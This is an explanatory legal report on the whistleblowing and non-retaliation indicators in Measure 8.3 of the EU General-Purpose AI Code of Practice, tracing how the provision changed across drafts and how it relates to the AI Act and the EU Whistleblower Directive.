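# Whistleblowing and non-retaliation in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

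## The Code, its signatories and EU whistleblower law

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models and offer them in the European Union. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025 to help those companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its Safety and Security Chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Under Measure 8.3 of that chapter, signatories (companies that have signed) are to promote a healthy risk culture. The measure lists seven example indicators of such a culture, two of which concern whistleblowing. Indicator 6 is that the company informs its workers every year of its whistleblower protection policy and keeps the policy readily available to them. Indicator 7 is that the company does not retaliate against a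 person who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from its models, if the person learned it through work for the company and has reasonable grounds to believe it.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, calls the two sentences "examples of indicators", so neither is an outright promise by the signatories. How much the two indicators help an employee depends on the Code's legal status and on the protection that EU whistleblower law gives without it.

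### Models with systemic risk

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and form part of many different products. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. EU law treats the chatbot as an AI system and the model as a component of it, and the Safety and Security Chapter concerns only models. The provider is, broadly, the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market under its own name.

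Only some of these models carry what the Act calls systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, for instance through products that other companies build on the model. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that when enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission gave these examples of such large-scale harm: cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, models that escape human control, and incidents with chemical,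 biological, radiological or nuclear material. A model that could help an amateur produce a dangerous pathogen would raise a systemic risk.

Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

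Article 55(1) places four duties on the provider of a model with systemic risk, on top of the documentation and copyright duties that Article 53 places on providers of general-purpose models more widely:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
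- to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's service that supervises these providers, and where appropriate to national authorities;
- to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. None of them mentions whistleblowers or company culture. The most natural basis for Measure 8.3 is the duty to assess and mitigate risks, since a company can hardly assess a danger that its staff are afraid to describe. That is a reasonable reading of a broad duty, but the whistleblowing indicators are only loosely tied to the Act's wording.

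### The standing of the Code in law

Article 56 of the AI Act instructs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Article 55(2) allows a provider of a model with systemic risk to rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard, a technical standard drawn up at the Commission's request, is available. In *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a reference site on the Act, describes the Code as not legally binding and puts the adoption of standards at August 2027 or later.

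Signing the Code is voluntary. A provider that signs signals its intent to adhere to the Code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The benefits of signing are mostly procedural. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance by other methods. Providers that do not sign have the same duties under the Act and must show other adequate means of meeting them. The Commission expects these providers to report how they intend to comply.

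Under the first of the Code's specific objectives, as Samwald and colleagues worded it, adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The AI Office could accept that a company follows the Code and still conclude that it has fallen short of Article 55. Adherence also does not create a presumption of conformity, a legal assumption that the company complies, which Article 55(2) attaches to harmonised standards.

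A signatory that punished an employee for going to the authorities would be acting against one of the Code's indicators of a healthy risk culture. Whether it had also infringed Article 55(1) of the AI Act would depend on how the punishment affected its assessment and mitigation of systemic risk.

### Who wrote the Chapter, and who has signed

The Commission had thirteen independent experts write the Code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, smaller companies, academics, rightsholders and civil society organisations, according to the European Commission's press release *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). No parliament voted on the text. Nine of the experts drafted the Safety and Security Chapter in three groups, chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, each with two vice-chairs. Schaake's group covered providers'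 internal governance, which includes Measure 8.3. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking, appointed by the Commission nine months earlier.

At the start of August 2025, just as the duties for providers began to apply, the European Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states are represented, found the Code adequate. The Commission called it an "adequate voluntary tool" for demonstrating compliance with the Act. This assessment covered the Code itself and did not certify the practices of any company that signed it.

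About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, as Euronews reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other fourteen are Aleph Alpha, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. The Commission updates the list as it confirms signatures, but does not explain on its page why the number is lower.

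xAI, the developer of the Grok models, appears separately because it signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. It must demonstrate compliance with the transparency and copyright duties by other adequate means. For whistleblowing the partial signature makes no difference, since Measure 8.3 sits in the chapter that xAI did sign.

However, the list overstates the reach of Measure 8.3. The Safety and Security Chapter is relevant only to what the Commission calls a small number of providers of the most advanced models, and many of the 21 companies are small or specialised. The list does not show which of them have a model with systemic risk. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are obvious candidates, but the chapter may be irrelevant to a company such as Fastweb, an Italian telecommunications operator.

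Meta is the most prominent company that has not signed the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the refusal on LinkedIn in July 2025, citing legal uncertainties for model developers and "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Bloomberg Law reported in *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Meta was still not on the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026. In the meantime, it did sign a similarly named code on labelling and marking AI-generated material, as Reinisch announced in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2026), but that signature does not commit Meta to Measure 8.3. Meta's workers in the EU still have whatever protection whistleblower law gives them, since it applies whether or not their employer has signed the Code.

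### Measure 8.3 within Commitment 8

The Safety and Security Chapter has ten commitments, each divided into more detailed measures. The first requires signatories to adopt a Safety and Security Framework (the Framework), a document describing how they assess and mitigate systemic risk. Most of the others deal with stages in a model's lifecycle, from identifying risks to reporting incidents. Commitment 8 covers who at the company is responsible for managing systemic risk.

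Measure 8.1 divides that responsibility into four parts. Oversight goes to a committee of the company's supervisory body, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. Ownership goes to the executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, and they delegate parts of it to operational managers. Support and monitoring of the company's risk management go to at least one other executive, perhaps a chief risk officer, who must not also be in charge of research or product development. Assurance, which means checking that the whole arrangement is adequate, goes to someone like the head of internal audit. The Code allows simpler arrangements for small and medium-sized companies, where a single member of the supervisory body may take on the main responsibility for oversight.

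Under Measure 8.2, the company's management bodies oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to the people with these responsibilities. These resources include staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. A chief risk officer who cannot obtain test results, or the computing time to rerun a test, has little power to do the job.

Under Measure 8.3, the company is to promote a healthy risk culture and take appropriate measures so that those with responsibilities under Measure 8.1 take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to systemic risk. Whistleblowing can support this when a manager has competing interests. If an engineer finds that a dangerous-capability test was run on the wrong version of a model, the executive who owns the risk may also own the launch date and may not want to hear about it. The engineer can use a working internal channel to report the finding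 to the people responsible for monitoring or oversight, and can still go to an authority if that fails.

The Code requires less documentation for the measure on risk culture (8.3) than for the measure on responsibilities (8.1). Measure 1.1 requires the Framework to describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk, but has no separate item for risk culture or a whistleblower protection policy. The AI Office receives the Framework unredacted within five business days of its confirmation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of Commitment 8 with practical recommendations, also concentrates on Measure 8.1, because the need for clarification is greatest there, and treats Measures 8.2 and 8.3 in less depth.

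Under Commitment 9, on serious incidents, signatories will help users, companies that build on the model and other third parties to report such incidents by telling them about any direct reporting channels. This provision is easy to mistake for whistleblower protection, but it is for outsiders and does not address how signatories treat their own workers.

### The Whistleblower Directive

The general EU law on whistleblowing is older than the Code and does not depend on it. Directive (EU) 2019/1937, the Whistleblower Directive, protects people who learn of a breach through their work. Article 4 covers employees, former employees, job applicants, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and the staff of suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report. A breach is an act or omission that is unlawful under the EU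 rules within the Directive's scope, or that defeats their purpose.

A person can report internally, to the organisation, or externally, to a public authority. Private employers with 50 or more workers must set up internal channels, but a worker may go straight to the authority. The law protects public disclosure, for example through the press, under narrower conditions, such as when earlier reports led to no appropriate action in time or when the danger to the public is imminent. Whichever route they take, whistleblowers are protected only if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when they reported it.

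Article 19 prohibits retaliation in any form, including dismissal, demotion, intimidation and negative assessments, as well as threats and attempts to retaliate. If a whistleblower takes the employer to court over a detriment, the court must presume under Article 21 that it was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted on duly justified grounds.

The Directive addresses the member states, so a worker normally relies on the national law that implements it. Under recital (d) of the Chapter, Measure 8.3 does not affect obligations under the Directive and these national laws, in conjunction with Article 87 of the AI Act, which applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. A company therefore cannot use its signature of the Code, or the loose wording of Measure 8.3, to excuse treating a protected reporter badly.

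## How the wording changed from the first draft to the final text

The drafters published three drafts of the Code before the final text of July 2025 and rewrote the whistleblowing provision each time. In the first two drafts, signatories committed to setting up whistleblowing channels and protecting the people who used them. In the third draft, signatories committed only to not retaliating against workers who told the authorities about systemic risks. The final text has no separate commitment on whistleblowing, but it includes non-retaliation as one of the seven example indicators under Measure 8.3.

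| Version | Place | Wording | Protected people | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Measure 19 | Signatories "commit to implement" channels and afford protections | "Covered persons" | Whistleblowing channels, and an AI Office mailbox if operational |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Commitment 18 | Signatories with more than 50 employees "commit to implementing" channels and protections; smaller ones are "encouraged" to | "Covered persons" under the Whistleblower Directive | Internal and external reporting, and an AI Office mailbox if set up |
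| Third draft, March 2025 | Commitment II.13 | Signatories "commit to not retaliating" | "Any worker" | The AI Office or, as appropriate, national authorities; an AI Office mailbox if it exists |
| Final text, July 2025 | Indicators 6 and 7 of Measure 8.3 | Yearly information and non-retaliation are "examples of indicators" | "Any person" with information from work for the signatory | The authorities; no mailbox |

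### The first two drafts

The European Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024 (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). Measure 19 committed signatories to whistleblowing channels and "appropriate" protections for "covered persons and activities". It did not define who or what was covered, but the drafters presumably had the Whistleblower Directive's categories in mind, because they printed Article 87 of the AI Act, which refers to the Directive, directly above the measure. Signatories would also proactively inform their employees of an AI Office mailbox for whistleblower complaints, if one was operational.

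Measure 19 did not mention retaliation, but Measure 17 did, in a provision on outside researchers who test models after release. Companies could support this testing by giving researchers access, resources and assurances of non-retaliation against legitimate research.

Below Measure 19, the drafters asked stakeholders whether the Code should highlight or clarify other parts of the Directive, and whether further whistleblowing measures would help assess and mitigate systemic risk.

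The answers shaped the second draft, which followed on 19 December 2024, as the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) records. In a note on the changes, the drafters explained that a variety of stakeholders wanted the Code to repeat the most important obligations under the Directive. Commitment 18 therefore listed five of them for signatories with more than 50 employees:

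- secure and confidential internal channels for written and oral reports;
- an impartial person or department to handle reports, acknowledge them within seven days and give feedback within three months;
- proper records that respect confidentiality and data protection;
- clear information about internal and external reporting;
- protection against all forms of retaliation, including dismissal, demotion and harassment.

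Companies of this size already had these duties under the national laws that implement the Directive, and the drafters described the list as highlights of existing law. The list was useful mostly because a signatory's staff, and the AI Office, could find the main duties in one place. Signatories with fewer than 50 employees were only encouraged to offer the same protections, and in particular to tell employees about an AI Office mailbox at least once a year. The thresholds left out companies with exactly 50 employees, although the Directive's duty to set up internal channels starts at 50 workers.

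The second draft went further than existing law in its potential key performance indicators (KPIs), which were proposed ways of checking whether a signatory had met a commitment. There were six for whistleblowing. A signatory would have:

- documented evidence of a policy under which employees could report wrongdoing freely, anonymously and without fear of retaliation;
- a description of how it told employees and stakeholders about protections and channels;
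- awareness work, such as training, at least once a year;
- anonymous internal channels specifically for concerns about general-purpose models with systemic risk;
- documentation of the AI-related reports it received, sorted by type of concern;
- documentation of how quickly it first responded and how long it took to act.

Article 6(2) of the Directive lets each member state decide whether employers must accept anonymous reports, but under the KPIs, every signatory would have been expected to provide for them. A company's own records of reports and response times would also have shown whether its channel worked, for example whether safety staff had raised the same concern about a model four times and waited months for an answer. Under Measure 20.2, signatories would have kept evidence that they had a whistleblower policy and had informed people about it, which the AI Office and national authorities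 could have requested.

Commitment 12, on security, contained a second whistleblowing provision. The commitment was meant to stop thieves, including insiders, from obtaining a model's unreleased weights (the numbers it learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of it). Measure 12.2(e) called for "clear and public security whistleblower policies which prohibit retribution", in line with Commitment 18. It was listed among ways to test and assure security, next to external security reviews and rewards for people who find vulnerabilities. A typical user of such a policy would have been an engineer who knew that too many colleagues had direct access to the weights. The measure was stricter than Commitment 18 in requiring the policy to be public.

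### Commitment II.13 in the third draft

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) replaced the page and a half of Commitment 18 with a single sentence, headed "Non-retaliation protections". Signatories would promise not to retaliate against any worker who gave the AI Office or, as appropriate, national authorities information about systemic risks from the signatories' models. They would also promise to tell workers at least once a year about an AI Office mailbox for such information, if one existed.

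The drafters had removed the internal channels, the deadlines for answering reports and the confidentiality rules. They had also removed KPIs from the whole Code, not only from the whistleblowing provision. They wrote that they had instead "sharpened the reporting Commitments", and told stakeholders not to expect KPIs in the final version.

Employees of large companies in the EU lost less than the cut in the text suggests, because the Directive and national law still applied. The cut removed the provisions that went beyond the law, above all the anonymous channels for raising AI risks and the records of how companies handled reports.

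Commitment II.13 was stronger than Commitment 18 in two respects. It applied to signatories of every size, so a developer with 30 employees would have promised not to retaliate, whereas the second draft had only encouraged such a developer to do so. It also covered information about systemic risks, whether or not anyone had broken the law. For example, a researcher might find that a model gives useful help with a dangerous pathogen, even though the company has followed every procedure the AI Act requires. She may have no breach to report under the Directive, but Commitment II.13 would have covered her finding.

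Commitment II.13 also had a serious gap, because it protected only workers who went to the authorities. Most employees with a concern would probably start with a manager or a colleague in the safety team. If the company demoted them at that stage, they could not have relied on Commitment II.13, whereas Commitment 18 had incorporated the Directive's protection for internal reports. The word "worker" was also less clear than "covered persons", because it left open whether a self-employed specialist hired to test a model would qualify.

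### The move into Measure 8.3

The final text places whistleblowing in the Code's provisions on risk culture, which had developed separately. In the second draft, the commitment on responsibility for systemic risk only encouraged signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. It suggested leadership that sets the tone, room to challenge decisions, and rewards for cautious behaviour and for flagging risks internally. Under Commitment II.10 of the third draft, signatories would commit to promoting such a culture. The whistleblowing provision became shorter over the same period.

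The final text dropped Commitment II.13 as a separate commitment and moved its content into the list of indicators under Measure 8.3, which succeeded the risk-culture part of Commitment II.10. The substance also changed in several ways. Other commitments lost their separate place in the same round, as the number of safety and security commitments fell from sixteen to ten.

A yearly notice about the company's own whistleblower protection policy replaced the promise about the AI Office mailbox. The Future of Life Institute (2025), in an assessment of AI companies' whistleblowing records, quotes indicator 6, under which a company makes the policy readily available to workers "such as by publishing it on their website". Publication is only one way to do this, whereas Measure 12.2(e) had called for a public policy on security whistleblowing. A full policy may give workers more useful information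 than a mailbox address, but neither indicator covers telling them about the reporting tool that the AI Office has since opened.

The protection against retaliation now covers "any person" with information from work for the signatory, including the self-employed tester whose position was uncertain in March. The final text also lists examples of retaliation, which makes it harder for a company to argue that only dismissal counts. However, it adds a condition of reasonable grounds, which Commitment II.13 did not have. The Directive has a similar condition, so this brings the Code closer to the law, but a company could dispute whether a person had such grounds.

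Commitment II.13 had left out internal reporting. It returned in another of the seven indicators, which covers whether staff use the company's channels and whether the company acts on their reports. This recovers some of the purpose of the second draft's KPIs, without the detailed records.

The most important change was to what signatories commit to do. In the March draft, they would "commit to not retaliating". In the July text, they commit to promoting a healthy risk culture, and not retaliating is an example of what indicates one. The difference is easy to miss. In its summary of the final text, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says providers are expected to foster a healthy risk culture, for example by "committing to not retaliating against employees" who disclose concerns to oversight authorities. CSET rightly presents non-retaliation as an example, but "committing"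 is the wording of the March draft, and "employees" is narrower than the final text's "any person".

The link to the Directive became looser as the text was revised. The first two drafts quoted Article 87 of the AI Act at the start of the provision, and the second draft also listed it among the obligations that the governance commitments were meant to fulfil. The commitments in the third draft did not refer to Article 87. In the final Chapter, Samwald and colleagues mention both the Directive and Article 87 in recital (d), but the Code's objectives refer only to compliance with Articles 53 and 55.

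### Reactions to the drafts

The clearest public objection came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies how AI and data affect society. In March 2025, its director, Gaia Marcus, said the third draft's safeguards were "considerably diluted from the first draft" and its whistleblower protections "seemingly stripped back". She gave no details on whistleblowing. She welcomed other parts of the draft, such as rules that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from external assessment.

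Marcus's remark is accurate about channels and supporting measures, which had shrunk to the mention of a possible mailbox. It is less accurate about retaliation, since the first draft provided only for "appropriate" protections and the third contained an explicit commitment not to retaliate. She was also commenting on a version that still had a separate commitment. The later change to indicators weakened the form of the provision much more.

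Two position papers in the German parliament's lobbying register give a view from the providers' side. Neither names its author. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* criticises many of the second draft's requirements as overly prescriptive or duplicative. These include a KPI-style expectation that companies devote a set percentage of engineering hours to a task, assessments every six months, and "non-restrictive" access for outside evaluators. The paper asks the drafters to streamline all measures and KPIs, but does not mention Commitment 18 or the whistleblower policies in Measure 12.2(e).

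*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* is similarly critical of the next version. It recommends making external assessment optional and removing several obligations, including reports on near-misses and rules on the qualifications of internal evaluation teams. It also recommends merging overlapping commitments, such as four on risk assessment and mitigation. Commitment II.13 is not among those four, and the paper does not object to it.

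The trade association techUK (2025) did not object to the whistleblowing provisions in its summary of the third draft. It told readers that providers should establish whistleblowing channels, although Commitment II.13 no longer called for any beyond the possible AI Office mailbox.

These documents do not support the idea that industry opposed the non-retaliation commitment, but they are only weak evidence that nobody did. A company could have objected in one of the 354 submissions on the first draft or the 336 on the second, or in the workshops the drafters held with providers.

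The note under Commitment 18 explained why the second draft was longer than the first. For the third, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote in general terms that they had streamlined, clarified and simplified the Code, but they gave no specific reason for replacing Commitment 18 with II.13. The recitals of the final Chapter do not explain why II.13 then became two indicators. Written feedback on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) described this as the start of the last drafting round. None of the three published drafts had treated non-retaliation as an indicator, so stakeholders could not comment on that change in the written consultations.

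## What Measure 8.3 requires of a signatory

Measure 8.3 consists of a one-sentence duty and a list of seven examples. The duty uses the wording "Signatories will", as the Chapter does throughout for what signatories undertake to do. A signatory will promote a healthy risk culture and take appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk under Measure 8.1 take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to that risk.

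The first part concerns the whole company. The second concerns a smaller group, such as the members of the risk committee, the head of research and the chief risk officer. The Chapter's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to achieve the purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so a company cannot defend a measure merely because it is customary or cheap. The glossary has no entry for "healthy risk culture". The seven examples of indicators are therefore the best guide to what the drafters had in mind:

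1. Leaders set the tone for a healthy risk culture, for example by explaining the company's Framework clearly to staff.
2. People can communicate clearly about decisions on systemic risk and can challenge them.
3. Staff who assess and mitigate systemic risk have suitable incentives and enough independence, which discourages excessive risk-taking and encourages unbiased assessment.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the Framework.
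5. Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on their reports.
6. The company informs workers every year of its whistleblower protection policy and keeps the policy readily available.
7. The company does not retaliate against a person who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, learned through work for the company, that the person has reasonable grounds to believe.

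Measure 8.3 joins the last two items in its list with "and/or". A company can satisfy indicator 6 with one email a year and a page on its website, whereas indicators 4 and 5 depend on how staff feel and behave. Indicator 7 is the only one a company satisfies purely by not doing something.

### Two readings of the list

On a narrow reading, a signatory may omit any of the seven indicators, including non-retaliation, if it promotes a healthy risk culture in some other way:

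1. The only things that signatories undertake in Measure 8.3 are in its first sentence.
2. An indicator is a sign that a company has fulfilled this duty, and the seven items are examples of such signs. Other signs may serve equally well.
3. "And/or" allows the signs to appear in any combination.
4. The drafters knew how to write a mandatory list and did not write one here.
5. The absence of one indicator is therefore not in itself a failure to fulfil the measure.

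The neighbouring measures strongly support reading non-retaliation in Measure 8.3 as an example rather than a minimum requirement. The glossary defines "including", in any grammatical form, as introducing the minimum set of items required. Measure 8.2 says that the allocation of resources "will include" staff, money, information and computing power, so a signatory has to cover all four. Measure 8.1 introduces its four responsibilities with "includes". Measure 8.3 instead calls its seven items "examples of indicators" of a healthy risk culture. If it had said that a healthy risk culture "includes" them, non-retaliation would have been part of the minimum. The drafters chose this wording after dropping the separate commitment not to retaliate that was in the March draft.

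Recital (f) of the Chapter also supports flexibility, because under it alternative methods merit consideration for wider use if they achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. For example, a developer with 30 employees might hold a weekly meeting where anyone can question a decision about a model, instead of running surveys that would be hard to keep anonymous in so small a team.

On a broad reading, retaliation against a person who reports a systemic risk is incompatible with the duty itself, whatever else the company does:

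1. Under recital (i), signatories recognise that every measure has to be read with its purpose in mind, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The recital describes this purposive interpretation as particularly important because AI develops so quickly.
2. A healthy risk culture serves the objective by bringing information about dangers to people who can act on it, and these include the authorities.
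3. Retaliation punishes someone for passing on such information and discourages colleagues from doing the same.
4. A company cannot promote a culture while acting directly against it.
5. A company that retaliates therefore fails to fulfil Measure 8.3, even if it can point to several of the other indicators.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. One vindictive manager can act against a culture that the rest of the company sincerely promotes. "Promote" also describes a continuing effort, and a single bad decision does not always disprove that effort. The premise is much stronger if the leadership ordered the retaliation, or learned of it and did not reverse it.

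The two readings can agree that signatories may leave out an example on the list, and they disagree about whether signatories may do the opposite of one. Under the broad reading, a company that never sends the yearly notice may do something else helpful instead. But a company that dismisses someone for reporting a concern has done harm that no other item on the list can make up for.

### The Commission's study of Commitment 8

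The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which the Publications Office of the EU dates to 28 October 2026, addresses how to interpret Commitment 8 and what providers should prioritise. It uses three common methods of legal interpretation. The literal method relies on the ordinary meaning of the words, the systematic method on the surrounding text and related law, and the teleological method on the purpose of a provision. The study also considers two general principles of EU law, proportionality (a duty should go no further than its purpose requires) and *effet utile* (a rule should be read so that it has practical effect).

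These methods support different readings of the seven indicators. The literal method supports the narrow reading, since an example of an indicator is ordinarily not a requirement. The systematic method mostly does too, because of the contrast with Measures 8.1 and 8.2, although recital (i) is also part of the surrounding text and weighs against it. Purpose and *effet utile* support the broad reading, because a duty to promote a healthy risk culture would achieve little if a company could fulfil it while dismissing the people who report risks. Proportionality is a good reason to let a small company skip surveys but not to let it retaliate, since refraining from retaliation requires no budget or staff.

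The study's abstract describes both parts of the duty in Measure 8.3 as things the measure "requires" of providers, and does not mention the indicators or whistleblowing. The study compares all three measures with best practices in other safety-critical industries and sets implementation priorities for each, but it provides a detailed checklist only for Measure 8.1. A checklist suits a measure about committees and job descriptions better than one about culture, but without one, companies have less help with Measure 8.3, which has the vaguest wording of the three.

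The study has limited legal weight. The Publications Office catalogue names no individual authors and lists the Commission's Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, which houses the AI Office, as corporate author. Commission departments are often listed this way for studies that outside experts wrote for them, so the listing alone does not make the interpretation an official Commission position. The abstract also describes a legal analysis with recommendations rather than guidelines the Commission has adopted.

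Official guidance would carry more weight, because under recital (i) the Chapter is to be interpreted in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act. The AI Office also discusses individual measures with signatories in a taskforce. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the taskforce's fourth meeting, in July 2026, covered monitoring models after release and transparency about web crawlers. Similar clarification of Measure 8.3 could settle whether retaliation is compatible with it.

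### A company that dismisses a reporter

Suppose a signatory meets indicators 1 to 5. Its chief executive explains the Framework at staff meetings, engineers challenge decisions, the risk team is independent, the last survey was encouraging, and internal reports lead to action. An evaluator on the risk team then tells the AI Office that a model due for release gives substantial help with cyberattacks, and that the company's report to the AI Office understates this. The company dismisses her for it.

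On the narrow reading, the company still shows five of the seven indicators, and the dismissal does not automatically mean it has failed to fulfil Measure 8.3. The AI Office would have to judge the culture as a whole. But the dismissal weakens the evidence for the other indicators. Members of the risk team who have watched a colleague lose her job are less independent, and a survey from the previous spring is a poor guide to how comfortable they now feel raising concerns. The company would need fresh evidence to keep relying on indicators 2 to 5.

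On the broad reading, the company has failed to meet the measure, and its good survey results do not change that. The dispute would be about the facts, mainly whether the company dismissed her because of the report or for an unrelated reason.

The second part of the duty can also lead to the same result. Suppose the head of research ordered the dismissal to protect a launch date, and also owns the systemic risk under Measure 8.1. The company was supposed to take appropriate measures to ensure a reasoned and balanced approach from this executive. It could reply that it had trained its executives and adopted clear rules, which the head of research ignored. That defence would be fair if someone independent had to approve the dismissal and was misled, but weak if the head of research could dismiss a member of the risk team without anyone else's approval.

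The broad reading is more convincing where the company's leaders were behind the dismissal, because it is hard to say those leaders promote a healthy risk culture. The company would still have a reasonable argument based on the wording, and an employee could not safely assume that the company would lose.

### Why Measure 8.3 has no safe harbour

A signatory is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1 if it meets all the conditions the measure lists, as appropriate for the systemic risks from its models. The conditions are arrangements for oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance, and the AI Office can check most of them against an organisation chart. A company with a different structure can still fulfil the measure, but has to show that it does. This may particularly affect established companies. The law firm Latham & Watkins warned in *EU AI Act* that the Code's guidelines for compliance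 and audit structures may conflict with existing processes and ideas of who is responsible for what.

Measure 8.3 has no such presumption. A signatory that shows all seven indicators has good evidence of a healthy risk culture, but the AI Office could still find a serious problem that the indicators do not cover. For example, the risk team might raise concerns freely and get answers, but have too little time before each launch to investigate anything properly. A signatory also does not fail the measure just because it lacks an indicator.

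A company cannot assume that publishing a whistleblower protection policy fulfils Measure 8.3, and a worker cannot treat the lack of a policy as proof that the company has broken its commitment. If the Code presumed that a company meeting all seven indicators had fulfilled the measure, companies that wanted legal certainty would have a strong incentive to rule out retaliation, even though the list would still be optional. But they might then collect evidence for the seven indicators and pay little attention to their risk culture.

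Records are more important without a safe harbour. Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in their systemic risk assessment and mitigation, so that they can show the AI Office on request that they adhere to the Chapter. If they rely on a particular best practice or a more innovative method for adherence, they also record why they chose it. The small developer that replaces surveys with weekly meetings should therefore be able to explain why the meetings work at least as well.

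The presumption in Measure 8.1 concerns only whether a signatory has fulfilled that measure. It is much narrower than the "presumption of conformity" that CSET (2025) attributes to the Code as a whole. However, the Act reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards.

### Whether the Framework must describe risk culture

Under point (3) of Measure 1.1, the Framework will describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk "as specified in Commitment 8". Commitment 8 also includes the promotion of a healthy risk culture, but point (3) covers only the allocation of responsibility, which is the subject of Measure 8.1. A company could therefore satisfy point (3) without writing about culture. The European Commission's study also mentions this duty in connection with Measure 8.1.

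Measure 1.1 more generally requires the Framework to contain a high-level description of the company's processes and measures "for systemic risk assessment and mitigation to adhere to this Chapter". This covers risk culture only if promoting such a culture counts as mitigation.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, interprets the requirement narrowly. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, last updated on 18 November 2025, is written from the perspective of an imaginary developer and includes a key showing which legal requirement each part derives from. According to the key, the general description covers Commitments 2 to 6, because Commitments 2 to 4 deal with assessment and Commitments 5 and 6 with mitigation. METR classes processes relevant to Measures 7 to 10 as not directly derived from the requirement.

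The glossary of the final Chapter contradicts this. It defines systemic risk mitigations as safety mitigations under Commitment 5, security mitigations under Commitment 6 and governance mitigations under Commitments 1 and 7 to 10. Measure 8.3 belongs to Commitment 8, so promoting a healthy risk culture is a governance mitigation. Measure 1.2 gives METR's interpretation some support, because the full process of assessment and mitigation there covers only Commitments 2 to 6. However, recital (i) gives defined terms their glossary meanings, and the general description in Measure 1.1 is meant to show how a company adheres to the whole Chapter. The better view is that a Framework has to describe, at least briefly, how the company promotes a healthy risk culture. It does not have to mention whistleblowing if the company relies on other methods.

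METR's example reaches much the same result in practice, since its section 6.3 is headed "Promotion of a healthy risk culture" and follows sections on responsibilities and resources, mirroring the structure of Commitment 8. The example is useful as a template but weak as authority, because METR drew on a Californian law as well as the Code, warned that the example may not fully comply with either, and stated that it does not represent what METR would recommend if there were no regulatory requirements.

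A company's Framework can also change how binding the indicators are. Under Measure 1.2, signatories will implement the processes and measures outlined in their Frameworks. Under Measure 1.3, they assess their own adherence at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market, and record any non-adherence and the reasons for it. A company that includes a rule against retaliation in its Framework therefore commits itself to something the Code gives only as an example. If it then dismissed the evaluator for going to the AI Office, it would have to record the dismissal as non-adherence, and plan remedies if there was a risk of further cases. These obligations also give a cautious legal department a reason to keep the Framework's passage on culture short and vague.

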